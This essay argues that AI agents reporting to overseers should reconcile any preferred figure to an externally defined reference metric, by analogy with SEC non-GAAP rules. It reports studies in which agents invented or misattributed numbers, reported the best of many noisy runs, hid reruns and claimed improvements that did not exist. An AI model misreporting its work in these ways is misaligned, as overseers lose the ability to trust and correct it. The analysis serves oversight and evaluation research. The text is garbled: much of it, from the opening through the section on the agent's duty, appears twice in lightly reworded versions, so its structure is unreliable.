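# Requiring AI Systems to Reconcile Their Preferred Figures to a Standard Metric

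## The reporting problem and the company rule behind the proposal

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, then reports on what it did. An overseer, which may be a person, a team or a monitoring system, reads the report and decides what happens next. The overseer seldom redoes the work, so the decision depends heavily on the figures in the report. Investors similarly depend on company reports. In the United States, a rule in force since 2003 addresses part of this problem by requiring any company that publishes its own version of its profit to also publish the standard version and list the amounts that separate the two. A similar rule could govern what agents report.

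Suppose an overseer gives an agent 200 fault reports about a piece of software and tells it to repair as many faults as it can. The agent repairs 120 and tries but fails to repair another 30. It sets aside 40 because the test environment would not start and 10 because it judged the reports too vague to act on. Its summary reads "80% of actionable faults repaired," which is true if "actionable" means the 150 cases it did not set aside. The agent repaired 60% of all the faults it was given.

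A ban on false statements does not catch this summary, because its claim is true. The overseer reaches the wrong conclusion because 50 cases dropped out of the denominator and the summary doesn't mention them. A wider ban could cover misleading omissions, as US securities law does, but somebody would then have to decide, case by case, which omissions mattered and what a reasonable reader would have concluded. People usually don't start that review until they are already suspicious. The company rule adds a blunter requirement, that the standard figure appear every time, whether or not the preferred one would have fooled anybody.

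### GAAP and non-GAAP figures

Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) are the standard rules for US company accounts. They determine which costs count against each year's revenue, and a company cannot leave a cost out of its GAAP profit because management considers it unrepresentative. A non-GAAP measure is the company's own version of a financial figure, which excludes amounts that the GAAP figure includes or includes amounts that it excludes.

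Suppose a company takes in $500 million in a year and spends $470 million on running its business. It also closes a factory at a cost of $30 million, pays its staff $25 million in shares, and writes off $15 million of the price it once paid for another firm's patents and customer lists. Under GAAP all of this counts, and the company has lost $40 million (leaving tax aside). Management would rather talk about a different number:

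| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| GAAP net loss | −40 |
| Add back the factory closure | +30 |
| Add back pay in shares | +25 |
| Add back the write-off of purchased patents and customer lists | +15 |
| Adjusted net income | +30 |

A loss of 40 has become a profit of 30, and every line is accurate. The three lines in the middle are the reconciliation, which lists each step from the standard figure to the preferred one and its amount. Each amount left out of the preferred figure is called an exclusion.

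A company can exclude a cost from its earnings figure without meaning to mislead. A factory closes only once, so someone forecasting next year's earnings has good reason to leave out the cost of closing it. Excluding pay in shares is harder to defend on that ground, because staff will expect it again next year. *Implicit Non-GAAP Earnings Guidance* (Kolev, Rodriguez-Vazquez and Wu, 2025) lists fourteen items that companies often exclude from core earnings. Nine are special items, such as severance, legal charges and write-downs, and five are recurring, including pay in shares and pension charges. Citing earlier research, the paper also notes that managers may change their definitions from one period to the next.

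By 2022, 53% of all companies that file with the regulator and 85% of those in the S&P 500 index gave adjusted, or non-GAAP, figures in their earnings announcements, according to numbers Kolev and colleagues take from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the body that writes GAAP. The practice remains common under the 2003 rule, which lets a company publish nearly any adjusted figure as long as it also gives the standard one.

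### From warnings to a rule

The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was uneasy about profit figures that companies devised themselves for thirty years before it had a rule for them. The release that proposed the present rule, the SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2002), recounts that the Commission warned in 1973 that such figures led to conflicting results and confused investors. The Commission accepted that GAAP profit was not always the best gauge of a business, but argued that the remedy could not be for each company to choose its own measure and present it "to its shareholders as Truth".

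A second warning followed in December 2001 that "pro forma" figures, as people then called them, could mislead if they obscured the GAAP results, and that they made it hard to compare one company with another or one quarter with the next. Early in 2002 the SEC brought an enforcement action against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts and found its use of pro forma figures materially misleading. The SEC could therefore already act against a deceptive adjusted profit under existing law, but it had to pursue each case individually and prove the deception.

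Congress wanted a more general rule. Section 401(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a broad reform of company reporting that became law on 30 July 2002, directed the SEC to write rules for any public disclosure of pro forma figures by a reporting company. Such a disclosure must contain no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes the figure misleading, and it must reconcile the figure with the company's results under GAAP. The Senate banking committee explained that, to reconcile the two figures, the company must publish the GAAP figure at the same time, so investors can at least compare them.

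The SEC's release said the new rules would apply whether or not a company's use of an adjusted figure broke the existing disclosure or antifraud rules. In addition to the ban on deceit, Congress had required companies to present such figures in a particular way, so a company could break the new rules without deceiving anyone. This matters a great deal for any attempt to apply the idea elsewhere.

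The SEC also coined the term "non-GAAP financial measure" to replace "pro forma", which its rules already used for other things, such as accounts that show a merger as if it had happened earlier. It adopted the rule in January 2003, in two texts that differ in scope.

### What a company must show

The broader of the two is the SEC's *Regulation G* (2003). It applies whenever a company, or someone acting on its behalf, publicly discloses material information (roughly, information important enough to weigh in an investor's decision) that includes a non-GAAP measure. The company must then present the most directly comparable GAAP measure and a reconciliation in a schedule or other easily understood form. The reconciliation must give amounts for past results, and for forecasts to the extent they are available "without unreasonable efforts", since some future costs, such as those of lawsuits,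 can't be predicted exactly. The rule also covers spoken disclosures. If an executive quotes adjusted profit on a conference call, the company can comply by posting the required figures on its website at the same time and telling listeners where to find them.

The words "most directly comparable" limit the company's freedom to choose a convenient starting point. EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) is a common adjusted figure. *Understanding the Requirements Related to the Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, a practitioners' guide from October 2025, explains why a company must reconcile EBITDA to net income and may not start from operating income, even where operating income is a GAAP figure. EBITDA adjusts for items, such as interest and taxes, that operating income never contained, so starting from operating income would make the list of differences look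 shorter than it is.

Regulation G also contains the ban on deception that Congress had asked for. A company may not publish a non-GAAP measure that, taken together with the information accompanying it, misstates a material fact or omits one that readers need in order not to be misled. Under the regulation, neither meeting its requirements nor failing to meet them in itself affects anyone's liability for fraud, so a company that attaches a perfect reconciliation to a deceptive announcement can still be liable for the deception.

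Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K applies more narrowly, to documents that a company files with the SEC, such as annual and quarterly reports, but its requirements are stricter. The text, in Deloitte's *Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*, repeats the requirement for a comparable GAAP measure and a reconciliation, and adds others. The GAAP measure must have "equal or greater prominence", meaning that it must be at least as visible in the report as the adjusted figure, judged by order, place, size and accompanying discussion. Management must also state why it believes the adjusted figure is useful to investors and, where this is material, what else it uses the figure for.

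A company also may not give an adjusted figure a title that readers could confuse with a GAAP title, or put it on the face of the GAAP financial statements. It may not exclude a charge as "non-recurring" if a similar charge arose within the past two years or is reasonably likely to recur within the next two. In the example above, management could not describe the $30 million factory closure as a one-off if the company had closed another factory the year before. The prominence requirement also applies to the earnings releases that companies submit to the SEC on Form 8-K, where most investors first see adjusted profit. SEC staff have since published guidance on which adjustments can mislead and what counts as undue prominence.

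A company can report unit sales, numbers of employees or subscribers, and similar operating statistics without reconciling them to anything. Neither text treats these as non-GAAP measures, because GAAP contains no figure from which they could depart.

### The 2026 review

Item 10(e) could change because the SEC is reviewing Regulation S-K, which contains it and is the SEC's central collection of disclosure requirements outside the financial statements. The SEC invited comments on reforming the regulation in January 2026. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins announced a comprehensive review. He argued that the regulation produces a great deal of immaterial information along with the material, and that burying shareholders in it does not protect them. He did not mention non-GAAP measures.

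In a comment letter of 1 May, a securities-law committee of the American Bar Association (2026) asked the SEC to loosen Item 10(e) until it resembled Regulation G. Failing that, the committee wanted "equal or greater prominence" to become "at least substantially equal prominence", and a general ban on misleading adjustments to replace the specific ones, including the two-year test. It would also drop the statement of why management finds the figure useful because, in the committee's experience, management nearly always gives the boilerplate answer that the adjusted figure reflects performance more accurately. The committee also complained that in 2003 the SEC had justified the extra strictness of Item 10(e) only by its consistency with earlier staff practice. The committee would keep the core of the rule, so companies would still have to show the comparable GAAP measure for past results and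 reconcile the two.

By late November 2026 the review had not visibly changed Item 10(e). On 1 September, Haughey (2026), in *A Summary of the SEC’s Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals*, listed the general amendments to disclosure practices as still to come and did not expect them before mid-2027 (the text prints 2017, evidently in error). A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), dated 23 November, describes a line-by-line review still in progress. The proposals that have appeared would not change Item 10(e). The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 10. A proposal from May would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, and Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes that adjusted figures in the new half-yearly form would remain subject to both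 Regulation G and Item 10(e).

### The duty carried over to an AI agent

Translated to AI agents, the rule requires an agent to show the reference metric, a standard measure defined by someone else, whenever it reports results to an overseer. If the agent also reports an adjusted figure, it must list every step from the reference metric to that figure, with amounts, and give the reference metric at least equal prominence. The report as a whole must not mislead the overseer.

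Under that duty, the agent with the 200 faults would have to open its report with "120 of 200 repaired, 60%". It could then add that the figure rises to 75% if it leaves out the 40 cases in which the test environment failed, and to 80% if it also leaves out the 10 vague fault reports. The agent can still give its preferred figure, but the overseer now knows that one fault in five went untouched because the test environment would not start, and can ask whether the agent caused that failure.

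The first of the three sentences deliberately goes further than Regulation G, which applies only when a company publishes an adjusted figure. That limit does little harm, because companies have to publish GAAP accounts anyway. An agent has no equivalent required report. If its duty began only when it gave an adjusted figure, it could avoid the duty by giving no overall figure and just mentioning the things that went wrong through no fault of its own.

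Companies already point investors toward an adjusted profit figure without forecasting one. Kolev and colleagues studied the earnings guidance of S&P 1500 companies from 2005 to 2021 and looked for cases in which managers gave guidance on items that companies commonly exclude, but no adjusted profit forecast. In the summer of 2009, for instance, Harley-Davidson's finance chief told listeners to expect total restructuring costs of $160 to $190 million over two years, and that day's press release called them one-time charges. The company did not forecast adjusted earnings, but an analyst could work out which costs to exclude. In their count, such hints make up 41.7% of all non-GAAP earnings guidance, and the companies that rely on them are less likely to receive a letter from SEC staff about non-GAAP measures.

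The case for putting the duty on agents rests on four premises:

1. The reporter has discretion over its figures.
2. A standard figure exists, and the reporter can bend it less easily than its own.
3. An overseer who sees both figures, and the differences between them, judges better than one who sees only the preferred figure.
4. Somebody can find breaches and penalise them.

The design combines parts of securities law by analogy. The experience behind those parts comes from companies and investors, so the conclusions about agents are inferences, and some of the premises apply to agents better than others do.

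A company can choose from many possible exclusions and may choose different ones the next year. An AI agent that writes its own summary has similar discretion, because it chooses the denominator, what counts as success, and which attempts to mention. The agent with the 200 faults made such a choice when it decided what "actionable" meant, and it could arrive at the more flattering number without intending to deceive anyone.

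The standard figure is where I would expect the analogy to strain, were one to build the thing tomorrow.

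## The reporting problem and the company rule behind the proposal

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, and then reports on what it did. An overseer, which may be a person, a team or a monitoring system, reads the report and decides what happens next. Overseers seldom redo the work, so their decisions depend heavily on the figures in the report. Investors depend similarly on company reports, and in the United States a rule in force since 2003 addresses part of this problem. A company that publishes its own version of its profit must also publish the standard version and list the amounts that make up the difference. A similar rule could apply to what agents report.

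In an invented example, an agent receives 200 fault reports about a piece of software and is told to repair as many faults as it can. It sets aside 40 because the test environment would not start and 10 because it judged the reports too vague to act on. Of the remaining 150, it repairs 120 and tries but fails to repair 30. Its summary reads "80% of actionable faults repaired", which is true if "actionable" means the 150 cases it did not set aside. The agent repaired 60% of all the faults the overseer gave it.

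A ban on false statements does not catch this summary, because its claim is true. The overseer is misled because the summary leaves 50 cases out of the denominator and doesn't mention them. A wider ban could cover misleading omissions, as US securities law does, but someone would then have to decide, case by case, which omissions mattered and what a reasonable reader would have concluded. Usually nobody starts on that until they are already suspicious. The company rule adds a blunter requirement that the standard figure appear every time, whether or not the preferred one would have misled anyone.

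### GAAP and non-GAAP figures

Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) are the standard rules for US company accounts. They determine which year's revenue each cost counts against, and a company cannot drop a cost from its GAAP profit just because management finds it unrepresentative. A non-GAAP measure is a company's own version of a financial figure, which leaves out amounts that the GAAP figure includes or adds amounts that it excludes.

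Suppose a company takes in $500 million in a year and spends $470 million on running its business. It also closes a factory at a cost of $30 million, pays its staff $25 million in shares, and writes off $15 million of the price it once paid for another firm's patents and customer lists. Under GAAP all of this counts, and the company has lost $40 million (leaving tax aside). Management would rather talk about a different number:

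| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| GAAP net loss | −40 |
| Add back the factory closure | +30 |
| Add back pay in shares | +25 |
| Add back the write-off of purchased patents and customer lists | +15 |
| Adjusted net income | +30 |

A loss of 40 has become a profit of 30, and every line is accurate. The three lines in the middle are the reconciliation, which lists each step from the standard figure to the preferred one and its amount. Each amount that the preferred figure omits is called an exclusion.

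Excluding a cost from earnings need not be misleading. A factory closes only once, so someone forecasting next year's earnings has good reason to set aside the cost of closing it. Excluding pay in shares is harder to defend on that ground, since staff will expect it again next year. Both kinds of exclusion are routine. *Implicit Non-GAAP Earnings Guidance* (Kolev, Rodriguez-Vazquez and Wu, 2025) lists fourteen items that companies often leave out of what they present as core earnings. Nine are special items, such as severance, legal charges and write-downs, and five are recurring, including pay in shares and pension charges. The paper also notes, citing earlier research, that managers may change their definitions from one period to the next.

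By 2022, 53% of all companies that file with the American regulator and 85% of those in the S&P 500 gave adjusted (non-GAAP) figures in their earnings announcements, according to numbers that Kolev and colleagues take from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes GAAP. The practice is common under the 2003 rule, which lets a company publish nearly any adjusted figure as long as it also gives the standard one and the overall presentation does not mislead.

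### From warnings to a rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was uneasy about profit figures that companies devised themselves for thirty years before it had a rule for them. *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2002), the release that proposed the present rule, recounts the SEC's 1973 warning that such figures led to conflicting results and confused investors. The SEC argued that where GAAP profit is not the best gauge of a business, the remedy cannot be for each company to choose its own measure and present it "to its shareholders as Truth".

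In December 2001 the SEC warned again about adjusted figures, then called "pro forma" figures. They could mislead if they obscured the GAAP results, and they made it hard to compare companies or quarters. Early in 2002 the SEC brought an enforcement action against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts and found its use of pro forma figures materially misleading. The SEC could therefore already act against a deceptive adjusted profit, but it had to be willing to take up the individual case and establish the deception.

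Congress wanted something more general. Section 401(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a broad reform of company reporting that became law on 30 July 2002, directed the SEC to write rules for any public disclosure of pro forma figures by a reporting company. The rules had to require that such a disclosure contain no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes the figure misleading, and that it reconcile the figure with the company's results under GAAP. The Senate banking committee explained that a reconciliation presupposes that the company releases the GAAP figure at the same time, so that investors can at least compare the two.

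The SEC's release said the new rules would apply whether or not a company's use of an adjusted figure broke the existing disclosure or antifraud rules. Congress had added a requirement about how figures are presented to the existing prohibition on deceit, so a company could violate the requirement without deceiving anyone. This is important for any attempt to apply the idea elsewhere.

The SEC also chose the term "non-GAAP financial measure" over "pro forma", because its rules already used "pro forma" for other things, such as accounts that show a merger as if it had happened earlier. It adopted the rule in January 2003, in two texts that differ in scope.

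### What a company must show

The SEC's *Regulation G* (2003) is the wider of the two. It applies whenever a company, or someone acting on its behalf, publicly discloses material information that includes a non-GAAP measure. Information is material, roughly, if it is important enough to weigh in an investor's decision. The company must also present the most directly comparable GAAP measure and reconcile the two measures in a schedule or another clear form. The reconciliation must give amounts for past results, and for forecasts as far as they are available "without unreasonable efforts", because some future costs, such as those of lawsuits, can't be known exactly. The rule also covers speech. If an executive quotes adjusted profit on a conference call, the company can comply by posting the required figures on its website at that time and telling listeners where to find them.

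The words "most directly comparable" limit the company's freedom to choose a convenient starting point. A common adjusted figure is EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. *Understanding the Requirements Related to the Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, a practitioners' guide from October 2025, explains why a company must reconcile EBITDA to net income and may not start from operating income, even where operating income is itself a GAAP figure. EBITDA adjusts for items, such as interest and taxes, that operating income never included, so starting from operating income would make the list of differences look shorter than it is.

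As Congress had ordered, Regulation G also bars a company from publishing a non-GAAP measure that, taken together with everything that accompanies it, misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep the measure from being misleading. Under the regulation, neither compliance nor noncompliance in itself affects anyone's liability for fraud. A company that attaches a perfect reconciliation to a deceptive announcement can therefore still be liable.

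Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K is narrower but stricter. It applies to documents that a company files with the SEC, such as annual and quarterly reports. The text, in Deloitte's *Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*, again requires a comparable GAAP measure and a reconciliation, but the GAAP measure must also have "equal or greater prominence". Prominence is how visible a figure is in a report, based on its order, place and size, and the discussion that goes with it. Management must also state why it believes the adjusted figure is useful to investors and, where material, what else it uses the figure for.

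A company also may not give an adjusted figure a title that readers could confuse with a GAAP title, or put it on the face of the GAAP financial statements. It may not remove a charge as "non-recurring" if a similar charge arose within the past two years or is reasonably likely to recur within the next two. In the example above, management could not remove the $30 million factory closure as non-recurring if the company had closed another factory the year before. The prominence requirement also applies to the earnings releases that companies submit to the SEC on Form 8-K. SEC staff have since published guidance on which adjustments can mislead and what counts as undue prominence.

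Unit sales, numbers of employees and subscribers, and similar operating statistics are not non-GAAP measures under either text. A company may therefore highlight its subscriber numbers without reconciling them to anything.

### The 2026 review

Item 10(e) could change, because the SEC is reviewing the regulation that contains it. In January 2026 the SEC invited comments on reforming Regulation S-K, its main set of disclosure requirements outside the financial statements. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins announced a comprehensive review, arguing that the regulation produces a great deal of immaterial information alongside the material, and that burying shareholders in it does not protect them. He did not mention non-GAAP measures.

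In a comment letter of 1 May, a securities-law committee of the American Bar Association (2026) asked the SEC to loosen Item 10(e) until it resembled Regulation G. Failing that, the committee wanted "equal or greater prominence" changed to "at least substantially equal prominence", and two of the specific bans on adjustments, including the two-year test, replaced by a general ban on misleading ones. It also wanted to drop the statement of why management finds the figure useful because, in its experience, management nearly always gives the same boilerplate answer, that the adjusted figure reflects performance more accurately. The committee also complained that in 2003 the SEC had justified the extra strictness of Item 10(e) only by its consistency with earlier staff practice. It would still keep the core of the rule, which requires companies to show the comparable GAAP measure for past results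 and reconcile the adjusted figure to it.

By late November 2026 the review had not visibly changed Item 10(e). On 1 September, Haughey (2026), in *A Summary of the SEC’s Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals*, listed the general amendments to disclosure practices as still to come and did not expect them before mid-2027 (the text prints 2017, evidently in error). A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) described a line-by-line review still in progress on 23 November. Two of the proposals already published show no sign of a change. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 10. A proposal from May would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, and Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes that adjusted figures in the new half-yearly form would remain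 subject to both Regulation G and Item 10(e).

### The duty carried over to an AI agent

Applied to AI agents, the company rule says that whenever an agent reports results to an overseer, it must show the reference metric, a standard measure defined by someone other than the agent. If the agent also reports an adjusted figure, it must list every step from the reference metric to that figure, with amounts, and display the reference metric at least as prominently. The report as a whole must not mislead the overseer.

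That duty would require the agent with the 200 faults to state "120 of 200 repaired, 60%" at least as visibly as anything else. The agent could then add that the figure is 75% without the 40 cases in which the test environment failed, and 80% without the 10 vague fault reports as well. It can still report its preferred figure, but the overseer now knows that one fault in five went unrepaired because an environment would not start, and can ask whether the agent broke the environment itself.

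The proposal deliberately goes further than Regulation G by requiring a reference metric in every report. Regulation G applies only when a company publishes an adjusted figure. That limit does little harm because the company has to publish GAAP accounts anyway, but an agent has no equivalent accounts. If the duty applied only when an agent gave an adjusted figure, the agent could avoid it by giving no overall figure and just mentioning the things that went wrong through no fault of its own.

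Companies already do something similar in their forecasts. Kolev and colleagues studied the earnings guidance of S&P 1500 companies from 2005 to 2021, looking for cases where managers gave guidance on items that companies commonly exclude from adjusted profit but did not forecast adjusted profit itself. On Harley-Davidson's earnings call for the second quarter of 2009, for instance, the finance chief forecast total restructuring costs of $160 to $190 million over two years, and that day's press release called them one-time charges. The company gave no explicit adjusted earnings forecast, but an analyst could infer which costs to exclude. By the paper's count, such hints make up 41.7% of all non-GAAP earnings guidance, and the companies that rely on them are less likely to receive a letter from SEC staff about non-GAAP measures.

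The case for putting the duty on agents rests on four premises:

1. The reporter has discretion over its figures.
2. A standard figure exists, and the reporter can bend it less easily than its own.
3. An overseer who sees both figures, and the differences between them, judges better than one who sees only the preferred figure.
4. Somebody can find breaches and penalise them.

The design is an analogy to several parts of securities law, which are based on experience with companies and investors. Its conclusions about AI agents are inferences from that experience, and some of the premises apply to agents better than others.

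A company can choose among many possible exclusions when it reports its preferred figures, and it may choose differently next year. An agent that writes its own summary has similar discretion over the denominator, the test of success and which attempts to mention. The agent with the 200 faults used that discretion when it decided what "actionable" meant, and it could arrive at the more flattering number without intending to deceive.

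The standard figure is hard to carry over from companies to AI agents because agents have no equivalent of GAAP. An outside body writes GAAP, and public companies must already report under it, so Regulation G only requires them to set an existing number beside a new one. In the example, the reference metric was easy to get because the overseer had supplied a list that anyone could count. If the instruction had been to find out why sales fell in the spring, there would have been no list. Much of what agents report is more like a subscriber count than net income, and the company rule leaves out subscriber counts. The SEC's 1973 argument eases this problem somewhat, since the standard figure does not have to be the best description of the work. It has to be common to all reporters and outside their control, and a fairly crude measure can meet both conditions.

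Whether a reconciliation helps the overseer judge better is an empirical question, and Congress more or less assumed the answer. The Senate committee claimed only that investors would be able to compare. Kolev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that analysts discount managers' exclusions when a company invokes the "unreasonable efforts" exception and gives no reconciliation, because they take the omission for opportunism. This is some evidence that reconciliation helps, but analysts are professionals with time to notice a gap. The worry behind the 2026 review would apply with some force to an overseer who reads hundreds of agent reports a day, because reconciliations make reports longer, and too many lines can overwhelm a reader even if they are accurate.

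The SEC does find companies in breach of the rule. *Understanding the Requirements Related to the Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* reports that these measures have been among the three most frequent subjects of SEC staff comment letters in almost every year since 2013, and that they were the most frequent in the year to June 2025. A comment letter is only a query, but the SEC also imposes penalties. In December 2018 it imposed a $100,000 penalty on a company because the headlines of two earnings releases gave only the adjusted figures, even though the GAAP figures appeared further down the page.

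An overseer of agents might find breaches more easily than the SEC does. The harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions, can record each step, and a checker can recount 200 faults in seconds. But a fine would not deter an agent, so the sanction would have to fall on the company that built or deployed it, or work through the agent's training and instructions. For instance, the overseer could send back any report that lacks the reference metric and treat the task as unfinished.

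## What goes wrong in AI agents' reports

The duty to reconcile is worth having only if agents mishandle their discretion over figures. Evidence on this grew quickly in 2026, as researchers compared agents' reports with the logs, code and result files the agents left behind. Many of the reports were unreliable, but a good part of what is wrong with them has nothing to do with choosing a flattering figure, and a reconciliation would do little to fix it.

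It helps to separate five faults. The table shows how each might look if it came from the repair agent in the earlier example.

| Fault in the report | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| Invented result | It reports 30 repairs as tested when it never ran the tests. |
| Misattributed number | It reports 120 repairs, but 120 is the count from an earlier version of the software. |
| Best of many runs | It works through the whole list 20 times and reports only the best total. |
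| Substituted metric | It counts a repair as soon as the program starts, although the overseer asked for repairs that pass the tests. |
| Buried bad result | It mentions on the ninth page that its repairs broke the login screen. |

Showing only the best run is selective reporting, which means showing true results chosen because they are favourable, without saying how they were chosen. Switching to a more favourable metric without saying so is much the same. Both resemble adjusted profit, so a rule borrowed from company reporting is likely to work best on them, and less well on invented results, which have no true figure behind them.

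### Invented and misattributed numbers

For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for a follow-up to their own work and the conditions that a paper on it would have to meet. Nine agents then wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the record.

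*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, which described the results as fabricated or "invalidated" in about 80% of the cases inspected. But a failed integrity check doesn't reveal whether the agent made a number up or copied a real one from the wrong place, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to the files from *Into the Unknown* to find out.

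An AI judge graded every paper four times against a list of criteria, which gave 540 judgments. Papers most often failed the criteria that compared them with the work behind them. They failed on the match between code and paper 52% of the time, and on the traceability of numbers 38% of the time. They failed criteria aimed at overt cheating, such as writing a desired value straight into the code, about 1% of the time. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine.

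The count of 114 failures depends somewhat on which AI model judged the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 of them, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6.

They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and 6 did not appear at all. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. In one case, a standard deviation was reported as an average error. In another, a paper reported a score for its proposed method that belonged to the baseline, the existing method it was supposed to beat.

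The 81% deserves some suspicion, and the reason is in the same paper. To test their software, the researchers shifted the last digits of reported numbers to make values that were certainly wrong. About 88% of those wrong values turned up somewhere in the agents' files anyway, because the files contain so many numbers. An invented number would therefore often have a match too, and an annotator could easily have filed it under misattribution. The annotators found a match for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, which is roughly what coincidence alone might produce. (The shifted values sat close to real results, where matches are probably commoner, so the comparison is rough.)

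Some of the examples look like real mix-ups, but others don't. For example, the only match for a reported overhead multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The study is good evidence that many of the agents' numbers lack proper support, but weaker evidence about how many the agents invented.

A reconciliation would do very little to stop an agent from inventing figures. The agent supplies the figures being reconciled, so the arithmetic can be perfect even when the starting figure is false. If the repair agent had repaired 90 cases, it could still claim 120 and write out a flawless list of steps from 60% to 80%. Similarly, a company's reconciliation to net income doesn't test whether net income is right, which is partly why outside auditors exist. Someone has to compute the reference metric from the record instead of taking it from the agent. A longer list of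 figures gives an agent that invents them more chances to contradict its own logs, but someone has to check the logs to find the contradictions.

Reconciliation is more likely to catch misattribution. If the harness computes the reference metric, a baseline score reported as the new method's result will disagree with it, and the agent will have to explain the difference. But this check covers only the figures that must be reconciled, and a research paper may contain hundreds of others.

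The results for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, hint at this problem. The judge rated its papers almost as highly on integrity as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet a program that matched each number to the result it was meant to describe could certify only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, against 63% of Sol's. The program missed about two thirds of the good numbers, so an uncertified number is not necessarily false. Still, the judge examined only two or three traceability criteria per paper, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 got its headline figures right while much of the rest was no more traceable than the weaker agents' work. If so, its papers would satisfy a duty that applied only to headline figures.

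### The best of twenty runs

Suppose an agent tries 20 variations on a training method, and none is better than the original. Their scores still differ by luck. Say the scores are independent and normally distributed around the original's score, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The agent reports the highest score.

Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single run gains less than x points. The probability that all 20 runs gain less than x is then Φ(x)²⁰. Differentiating gives the probability density of the best run, and averaging x over that density gives the gain the agent can expect to report:

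E[best of 20] = ∫ x · 20 · φ(x) · Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87 points

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of x. So the agent can expect to announce an improvement of about 1.87 points from a change that does nothing. It doesn't need many attempts to get most of this. The best of 5 runs gains 1.16 points on average, and the best of 100 gains 2.51.

The mean of all 20 runs has an expected gain of zero, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 points. If the overseer makes that mean the reference metric, the false improvement disappears. The agent may still report its best run, but the reconciliation must then include the line "choice of best run, +1.87", which few readers would mistake for progress.

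This works only if the list of runs is complete, so the count should come from the harness. The mean is also a poor measure when one of the 20 variations really helps, because the 19 failures dilute its effect. Rerunning the best variation would then be fairer, since any luck in its first result would not carry over. Statisticians can also correct for this kind of selection, but only if they know how many runs there were.

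Real agents' scores are noisy enough for this to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, using three models and two harnesses. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable. With that much noise, and under the same assumptions as before, the best of 20 runs would show a gain of at least 2.8 points. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

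The noise can be worse on a small test. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a record of 5,024 runs of small coding agents, one kind of score had a standard deviation of about 1.56 tasks out of 58. The best of 20 such scores would be nearly 3 tasks, or 5 percentage points, above the mean. The paper also covers three modified agents that came top in their first round of tests. On new tasks their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and the paper does not count even the last as an improvement, because it failed a test across different code repositories. A careful reporter checks top scorers this way, which requires a second set of tests.

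Agents given the same choice have been less careful. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can discover a new machine-learning technique. The agents had to devise a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. A summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 performed with 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access.

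Neither agent came close. Struggling to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, though its write-up claimed that it did. That write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention them.

According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents submitted the best result separately for each dataset, which inflates the score considerably more than choosing the best run overall. Suppose there are four datasets, each with independent noise of 1 point. Averaging over the four halves the noise, so the best of 20 whole runs gains only about 0.93 points by luck. Picking the best run for each dataset gains about 1.87 points on each, so the average also rises by 1.87. The submitted figure would combine results from different runs, and no single run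 would have achieved it.

A reconciliation catches this fault more cleanly than the other four. The harness already records how many training runs took place, and getting from the mean to the best result takes one subtraction.

### Substituted metrics and buried results

InnovationEval also shows how much a result can depend on the choice of metric. Owen and Bye write that, on a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement in the human paper. But the method also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when they compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope.

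Neither figure is false, but they measure different things, and someone paying for the computing would mostly want the second. A reconciliation would start at 15% and show separately how much of the difference comes from ignoring the slower training and how much from counting the out-of-scope part. The reader could then accept one adjustment and reject the other. The overseer has to fix the metric in advance, because an agent that could choose it would choose progress per training step and have nothing to reconcile.

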